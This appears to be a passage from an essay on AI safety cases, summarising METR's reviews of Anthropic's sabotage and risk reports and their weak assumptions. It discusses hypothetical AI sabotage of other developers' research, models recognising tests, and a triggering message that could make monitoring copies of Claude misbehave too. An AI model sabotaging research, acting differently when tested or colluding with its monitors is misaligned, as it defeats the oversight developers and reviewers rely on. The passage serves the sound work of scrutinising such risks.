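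In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the safety cases AI developers and researchers build mostly argue that a system is safe because nobody found a problem when it was ready for release, whereas aerospace engineers also rely on decisions they made throughout design and development. They also point out that the original cyber safety case supported its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument in between. Without that argument, the developer has nowhere to state a sideclaim. Barrett and colleagues tried to supply the missing reasoning with the seven-day argument.

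METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found an unstated assumption of another kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. One of the eight routes to catastrophe was sabotage of research at other large AI developers. The argument about that route assumes that no such developer uses a Claude model on a large scale with weaker safeguards. METR wanted Anthropic to list this among its assumptions, as Anthropic had done in its 2025 report.

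The same review found that Anthropic's arguments against three of the eight routes all relied on a single assessment of the model's alignment. METR thought this assessment was not sensitive enough, partly because the model may recognise tests. If it missed a dangerous tendency, all three arguments would be weaker. The review also notes that a message that triggered misbehaviour in one copy of Claude might do the same to the copies monitoring it. It recommends using several different language models for important checks. This should help, although Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers also make similar mistakes.

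Some premises had little evidence behind them. To argue that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five at first thought it already could or probably soon would, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. In a separate review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR (2026) concluded that such a survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

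In an earlier and more basic criticism, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) said it was unclear how much weight each source of evidence carried, and asked Anthropic to state which evidence would change the conclusion if it were wrong. The reviewers had also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions they expected to matter most. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether two pieces of evidence independently support a claim or whether the claim depends almost entirely on one of them.

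In all three reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low, even where it found the argument inadequate. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the February 2026 report's conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. In the sabotage review, METR likewise drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. These are good reasons to believe the models were safe, but Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release them.

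Anthropic now states one of its main structural assumptions openly. The seventh of eight numbered claims about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. A reviewer can challenge that claim directly by looking for a route to harm that the company missed. The report also lists ways its assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

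How rigorously reviewers can challenge a safety case depends on their access to information and their freedom to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR (2026) drew on extensive private data as well for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
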